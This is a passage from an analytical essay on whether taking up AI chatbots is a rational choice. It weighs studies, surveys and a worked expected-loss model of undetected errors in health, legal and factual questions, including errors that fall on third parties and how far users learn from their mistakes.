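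The result might not hold for health, for three reasons. The political topics were widely discussed, so the models had probably seen a lot of accurate text about them. Patients have to decide which symptoms to report, whereas people researching immigration policy don't have to describe anything about themselves. And the trial averaged people's beliefs over many statements, so learning about some could offset a mistake about another, but learning other medical facts doesn't offset a wrong decision about whether to call an ambulance.

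The Oxford trial, which also used models from 2024, made the comparison directly for health questions. People with chatbots were worse at identifying conditions than people without them, and about as good at deciding what to do. The two trials suggest that chatbots of that generation were a reasonable substitute for search when people wanted to learn about a public issue, but offered no advantage when they had to assess a medical problem. The search side of both comparisons may also be out of date, because search engines increasingly put AI-written summaries above their results.

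Some political questions are like medical ones in that a single wrong answer can do harm. A voter who gets a registration deadline wrong may lose the chance to vote, even if they have learned a lot about immigration. That error would barely change the results of a trial that measured general political knowledge.

### When someone else bears the cost

In many cases, the user of a chatbot saves time and someone else is harmed by its mistakes. Suppose a teacher saves an hour by asking a chatbot for a history worksheet. If the worksheet contains a false date that the teacher doesn't notice, thirty pupils may learn it, and they are less likely to spot the error than the teacher was. Counting only the teacher's own expected loss would leave out nearly all of the harm.

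Court filings are another example. A client may lose money because a lawyer relied on a case that a chatbot invented. The client didn't choose to use the chatbot and may not know that the lawyer did.

Patients are often in a similar position. In Pew Research Center's June survey (2026), 16% of American adults said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, while 46% weren't sure. More than half felt they had little or no say in whether providers used it, and 63% wanted more say. Pew asked about AI of any kind, including programs that analyse scans or schedule appointments, so the 16% isn't an estimate of how many doctors consult chatbots. The survey does show that few patients could check for AI errors, because people who don't know that their provider has used AI have no reason to look for them.

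Doctors may catch mistakes that patients would miss, and many patients could benefit if AI gives doctors more time or better information. But a doctor's use of a chatbot is morally different because the patient has often had no chance to accept or refuse the risk, while patients who consult one themselves have accepted some risk, even if they underestimate it. In the Pew survey, 81% of those asked thought providers should tell patients when they use AI to make a diagnosis.

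Chatbots can also harm people by misrepresenting them. The EBU and BBC found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the answers that included them. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented a quotation from the city council and altered one from the head of the trade union Unite. ChatGPT got the timing of a murder investigation wrong. Merseyside Police had reopened it while Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison, was still appealing his conviction, but ChatGPT wrote that they did so after the courts cleared him. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer called it materially unfair to the police.

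When a chatbot distorts an accurate article, it can also harm the publisher, even if the reader who asked for the summary loses nothing. In separate BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

A task may be unsafe even if the user can tolerate its errors. A blogger who publishes a chatbot's draft on vaccine side effects may not much mind a wrong detail, but a reader might rely on it. The risk depends on who ends up using the text, which chatbot companies' conversation records don't show.

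### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Documented mistakes prove that chatbots can mislead people, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims in February 2026 and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, several models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. On its own, the count doesn't give an error rate, because 39 errors could come from 100 answers or 10,000. The charity also chose claims that were already misleading people online, so even an error rate would apply only to questions about such claims.

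Reports of actual harm have the same problem, along with others. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = uses × rate of harm × chance that someone records the harm

Advanced Television reports that the number of AI incidents involving child safety in records kept by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, doubled between 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT launched and grew to more than 700 million weekly users in that time, so the number of incidents per user could have fallen steeply even as the total rose. Journalists may also have begun to look harder for such cases.

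Harm from chatbot errors is more likely to be recorded in some settings than in others. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the other side has a strong reason to look it up, and the judge may describe the mistake in a published decision. If a patient waits a day too long to seek care because of a chatbot's advice, the hospital will record the illness but may never learn about the advice. So a database with thousands of court cases and only a handful of medical ones would not show that legal questions are more dangerous than medical ones.

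A lack of recorded harm isn't very reassuring either, unless the number of cases examined is large. Suppose researchers followed up 1,000 people who had asked a chatbot a health question and found that none had come to serious harm. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate the study would have a 5% chance of finding no cases (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). OpenAI says at least 5% of ChatGPT messages relate to healthcare, which would have been about 130 million messages a day in June 2025. If each carried a 0.3% risk, about 390,000 a day would lead to serious harm. The real number may be far lower, but a study of 1,000 people couldn't rule out one that high.

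Hospitals could learn more by asking patients whether they consulted a chatbot before coming in and what it advised. But to turn the answers into a rate, researchers would also need to find the people who followed similar advice, stayed at home and recovered.

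## Whether taking up chatbots was a rational choice

Using a chatbot is worthwhile when the time and effort it saves outweigh the time spent checking its answers and the harm from errors the user misses. On plausible assumptions, most people benefit overall. But a few serious questions cause most of the harm, and users get little feedback from which they could learn this.

### A worked example

This formula for the expected loss includes the detection rate:

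expected loss = sum over tasks of (share of use) × (error rate) × (1 − detection rate) × (cost of an undetected error)

The formula gives the average loss per message. The table shows the loss for 100 messages, with costs in minutes.

| Kind of task | Messages | Error rate | Detection rate | Cost of an undetected error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-tolerant | 32 | 5% | 90% | 1 minute | 0.2 minutes |
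| Ordinary factual | 62 | 10% | 30% | 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| High-stakes | 6 | 10% | 20% | 200 minutes | 96 minutes |

All the inputs are assumptions, some better founded than others, and the costs are guesses. The shares roughly follow Chatterji and colleagues, who found that writing and creative ideas made up 32% of ChatGPT messages, and health and similar advice 6%. The middle row covers everything else, including pictures and greetings, so it is slightly biased against chatbots. The 10% error rate is slightly below OpenAI's figure for the share of replies from its main August 2025 model that contained a major error. The detection rates are low because people in experiments accepted most wrong answers.

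The total is about 118 minutes, and 81% of it comes from the six high-stakes messages.

Someone who knew only that the same OpenAI model got 47% of SimpleQA questions wrong might assume that 47% of all its replies were wrong. If users noticed none of these errors and each wasted five minutes, they would lose 235 minutes over 100 messages. That is twice the figure from the table, so in this case the defence is right that the benchmark overstates the risk.

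The result reverses if each serious error wastes 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours). The expected loss then rises to 502 minutes, and the benchmark calculation understates it by more than half. The two methods agree when each serious error wastes about 440 minutes. Whether benchmarks exaggerate the risk therefore depends on how much time the worst errors waste, which nobody has measured well.

Whether the chatbot is worth using also depends on its benefit. If each message saves three minutes, or 300 minutes in all, using the chatbot saves time overall as long as an undetected high-stakes error loses the user less than about 580 minutes, just under ten hours. If the user also spends an average of half a minute checking each message, that limit falls to about 475 minutes.

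### Using a chatbot for some tasks and not others

A person can send a chatbot some of the 100 messages and not others. In the example, someone who sends all of them gains 300 minutes and loses 118, for a net gain of 182. Someone who keeps the six high-stakes questions for a perfectly reliable source gains 282 minutes and loses 22, for a net gain of 260. Taking up the chatbot was a good decision for both, but the first person would have done better not to use it for those six questions.

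Few people have a perfectly reliable source, though. If a web search would leave the user with an undetected error just as often, the chatbot still saves three minutes and adds no risk. If the rate is 5% for search and 8% for the chatbot, the chatbot adds an average loss of six minutes per high-stakes question, twice the time it saves. Randomised trials with 2024 models found chatbots about as good as search for learning about politics, but worse than people's usual methods for identifying a medical condition. The chatbot may therefore be the better choice for some serious questions but not others.

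### Three meanings of a good choice

A choice is rational if it makes sense given what the person could reasonably know at the time. It is beneficial in hindsight if the person ends up better off. It is good for society if total gains exceed total losses, including the gains and losses of people who never used a chatbot.

The outcome of relying on a chatbot doesn't always show whether the choice was rational. A tenant who takes an appeal deadline from a chatbot without checking, and happens to get the right date, has benefited from a careless choice. Another tenant might check the date against an outdated official page and lose the appeal despite behaving sensibly.

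The worked example shows how a choice can be good for the user but bad for society. Suppose an undetected high-stakes error causes a total loss of 1,000 minutes, 200 for the user and 800 for other people, such as a lawyer's client or a teacher's pupils. The user expects to save 300 minutes and lose 118, so using the chatbot makes sense for them. But everyone together saves 300 minutes and loses 502. Other people can also benefit, as when a doctor who saves time on paperwork sees more patients, and the calculation would have to include those benefits too.

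### Whether a message saves three minutes

The assumed benefit of three minutes per message is about right for an average worker but misleading for many individuals. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that workers who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working. That is about 91 minutes in a 40-hour week, or about what 30 messages would save at three minutes each. The average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025. The comparison is rough because most of those messages were unrelated to work and people also use other chatbots. Savings also varied widely between workers. About half saved almost no time, while a small group reported savings of over 20%.

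People also overestimate the time chatbots save on small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,001 Americans to work alone or with GPT-4o on tasks that took less than five minutes, such as finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. A separate group, asked to predict how long the tasks would take, expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. The actual difference was 7.5 seconds, small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions, such as adding 27 and 56, people with the chatbot were ten seconds slower, and writing the prompt took longer than reading the reply.

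If each message saved 7.5 seconds, 100 messages would save 12.5 minutes, less than the time lost in the example on ordinary factual questions alone. That comparison is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because many requests replace much longer work and an error in a thank-you note rarely does any harm. Still, a chatbot can save the least time on tasks where mistakes are most harmless.

Chatbots can also reduce mental effort. In the same experiment, people who had to use the chatbot rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those working alone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) also reports lower effort with no difference in time. It is reasonable to use a chatbot to make a dull task less tiring, even if it saves no time. But when participants in another of Yu and colleagues' experiments could choose whether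 to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't.

Professionals can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. A later experiment suggested a speed-up of about 18% for programmers from the original group and 4% for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. In a separate METR (2026) survey, technical workers' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

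At the other extreme, Anthropic estimates that the tasks people brought to Claude in February 2026 would have taken an average of 184 minutes without AI, compared with 14 minutes with it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. This would make three minutes per message look far too low. But many people would never have spent three hours on the task without Claude. For them, the benefit is the value of the finished product, which may be much less than the value of three hours of their time.

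### Continued use as evidence

People's behaviour provides evidence that doesn't depend on these estimates. If chatbots did more harm than good, one might expect users to give them up, but their use has kept growing. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024.

Growth in the number of users could reflect hype, so it is more informative to follow people who have already tried the product. Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest group of ChatGPT users sent somewhat fewer messages over the course of 2023, but their use began to rise again in late 2024 and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. These figures cover the whole group and count people who had left as sending zero messages, so the growth can't come simply from dropping disappointed users from the average.

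This is good evidence that users found ChatGPT useful, and the timing suggests that they responded to better models. It is much weaker evidence that they had weighed the risks correctly, because a person who never discovers that an answer was wrong has the same reason to come back as a person who got a right one.

Habit may also explain some chatbot use. In the last of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people first did two tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then chose how to do two more easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer. The experiment shows that people can use a chatbot more without getting more out of it. However, the researchers measured the effect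 only minutes after the first tasks, so it may not last. The stakes were also low, and the chatbot was right below the answer box.

### What people would accept to give up chatbots

Economists try to measure the benefit of free products by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without them. This estimates consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In slides on work with Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist Avinash Collis estimated that Americans got $97 billion of surplus from generative AI in 2024. He multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months.

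Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe two later surveys. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much users would need, on average, to give up the tools.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
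|---|---|---|
| Average per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total value to users reached $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth since then came from new users.

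The defence is about people in general, so the gap between the average and the median matters. About 12% of users in the March survey would have refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. The typical user would have given up every AI tool for a month for the price of a lunch. In an earlier, smaller survey, from December 2024, the median was $0.52. It is hard to argue that most people at that time were getting a benefit large enough to justify a large risk.

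The valuations also cover only the benefits and losses that users know about. In the worked example, a person who sends 100 messages a month loses 118 minutes to undetected errors, or about $39 at $20 an hour. If their valuation left out this loss entirely, subtracting it would more than cancel a surplus of $11.48 but leave most of a surplus of $124.50. Some users may already allow for errors in a general way, so subtracting the whole $39 could count part of their loss twice.

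In the surveys, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that people who used AI to look for information, get practical guidance or solve technical problems valued it more than otherwise similar people who didn't. Using it for writing made no significant difference. So the value people put on chatbots seems to come largely from factual questions and advice, the uses where undetected errors are the greatest concern. Anyone making this defence can't count that value as a benefit while treating the errors as confined to minor uses.

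Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real offer. They also leave out good and bad effects on anyone but the user. Their figures are therefore evidence that many people feel better off with chatbots, but they don't settle whether society is better off.

### High use and low trust

Surveys suggest that most people know chatbots can be wrong. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, barely changed from 22% the year before (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). Another 76% said they could trust it "only some of the time" or "hardly ever".

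At least 30% of adults must therefore have used AI for research without thinking they could trust it most of the time. This is some of the best evidence that users were not simply naive. People can rationally consult a source that is often wrong, such as a well-read but careless friend, if they treat the answer as a lead to follow up.

AP-NORC (2026) found similar doubts. About half of American adults were not very confident, or not at all confident, that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable, although confidence had improved somewhat. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in the summer of 2026. Many of the doubters may rarely use AI, so the survey is weaker evidence of how the most frequent users feel.

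General distrust may not protect people when they read a particular answer. People who say they can trust AI "only some of the time" are probably too pessimistic on average, since about nine in ten replies to ordinary prompts had no major error even in 2025. Yet in experiments, people went along with most of the wrong answers they saw. They may underestimate chatbots in general and still trust a particular reply too much, because a reply that looks sensible gives them no obvious reason to apply their general doubts to it.

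The same difficulty arises with health. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that 29% of American adults used AI at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true information from false. This is confidence in their own judgment rather than in the chatbot, so someone who has it can distrust AI and still see no need to check its answers.

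### Whether experience teaches users

The argument that taking up chatbots was rational depends on people learning which tasks are safe. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study based on users' own accounts, describes how this can happen. People rely on an answer, see how things turn out, and adjust their trust, with more caution when the stakes are high.

This works only if they see how things turn out. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* traces the term to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced it in 1973. A car repair is often a credence good, because the driver may never know whether the new part was necessary, but a meal isn't, because the diner can taste it. Among the things people ask chatbots for, an explanation of a medical symptom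 is more like the repair, and a reworded email is more like the meal.

An experiment with chatbots confirms that people need feedback to learn which ones to believe. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

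The conditions were harder than in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that people found difficult, averaging 47% in a trial run. A chatbot told to defend a false answer may also be more persuasive than one that makes an honest mistake. And people at home may notice a mistake later, for example when they get a letter from the tax office. However, participants tended to trust the chatbot from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. If people begin that way at home, errors they never discover won't make them more careful.

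In the worked example, the user gets little experience of the errors that matter. The user notices about 3.4 errors per 100 messages: roughly 1.4 in error-tolerant tasks, 1.9 in ordinary factual answers and only 0.12 in high-stakes ones. At 26 messages a week, the user notices one high-stakes error about every seven months. Someone could pay close attention to every mistake they caught and still conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that chatbot errors are mostly a minor nuisance.

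Data from Claude seem to show the opposite. In Anthropic's sample from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded in 73.1% of their conversations, compared with 66.7% for newer users, PPC Land reports. Some of the gap exists because the two groups brought different tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 percentage points, or about 4 after also allowing for model, country and type of use. Experienced users were also less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to work on the result in several steps.

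This may reflect learning, but Anthropic points out that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who had poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed 55% of the time and the other half 79%, for an average of 67%. If two-thirds of the less successful group leave and everyone else stays, the average rises to 73% without anyone improving.

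Claude also judged its own success, so it could miss the same false statements as the user. Experienced users' success rate will rise if they are better at explaining what they want, but it might not if they are better at spotting a false date. The result supports the claim that people learn to get more out of a chatbot, but it provides very little evidence about whether they learn to avoid its hidden errors.

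### From 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 chatbots have become much more accurate, but people now ask them more factual questions. The first change reduces the expected loss per message and the second increases it. The table compares the two effects, using the same detection rates and costs as before. No detailed breakdown of ChatGPT use exists for 2023, so the early column uses the share of writing from July 2024. Its 20% error rate is close to the share of false replies in a sample of 2023 conversations, though most of those replies came from weaker models than ChatGPT's. The 4% for 2026 is a rough projection from OpenAI's tests. The high-stakes shares are invented, and they double over the period to give plenty of weight to the increase in serious questions.

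| | Early use | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-tolerant messages | 40 | 28 |
| Ordinary factual messages | 56 | 64 |
| High-stakes messages | 4 | 8 |
| Error rate on factual and high-stakes messages | 20% | 4% |
| Expected loss per 100 messages | 167 minutes | 60 minutes |
| High-stakes cost at which use stops paying | about 410 minutes | about 1,140 minutes |

Better accuracy easily outweighs the shift toward high-stakes questions. The loss falls by almost two-thirds even though those questions double, and it would be only about 78 minutes in 2026 even if users stopped noticing errors altogether. The shift would have cancelled the gain only if high-stakes questions had grown about as fast as the error rate fell, or if people had begun to ask questions where a mistake does several times as much harm.

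In 2023, whether taking up a chatbot was rational depended heavily on what a person used it for. Using one to polish letters was a good choice on any reasonable assumptions, but relying on one for legal research meant taking a large risk for a modest saving. OpenAI's chief executive and independent experts had publicly warned against using chatbots for facts. Trying one was still rational, since it was free and a person could stop at any time.

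By 2026, using a chatbot for everyday questions of fact is much easier to justify. With a 4% error rate and a 20% detection rate, 3.2% of answers contain an error that the user misses. If a missed error wastes five minutes, the expected loss is less than ten seconds per question, so a chatbot is worth using even if it saves only a little time. Chatbots have also improved on high-stakes questions, but their answers still need checking. Compared with using a reliable source, accepting an unchecked answer that saves three minutes is worthwhile only if a missed error would do less harm than losing about 94 minutes. A missed tax deadline or a wrong drug dose can easily do more harm than that.

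Better models also make those remaining errors harder to learn from. In the 2026 column, a user who sends 26 messages a week would notice a high-stakes error only about once every 14 months.
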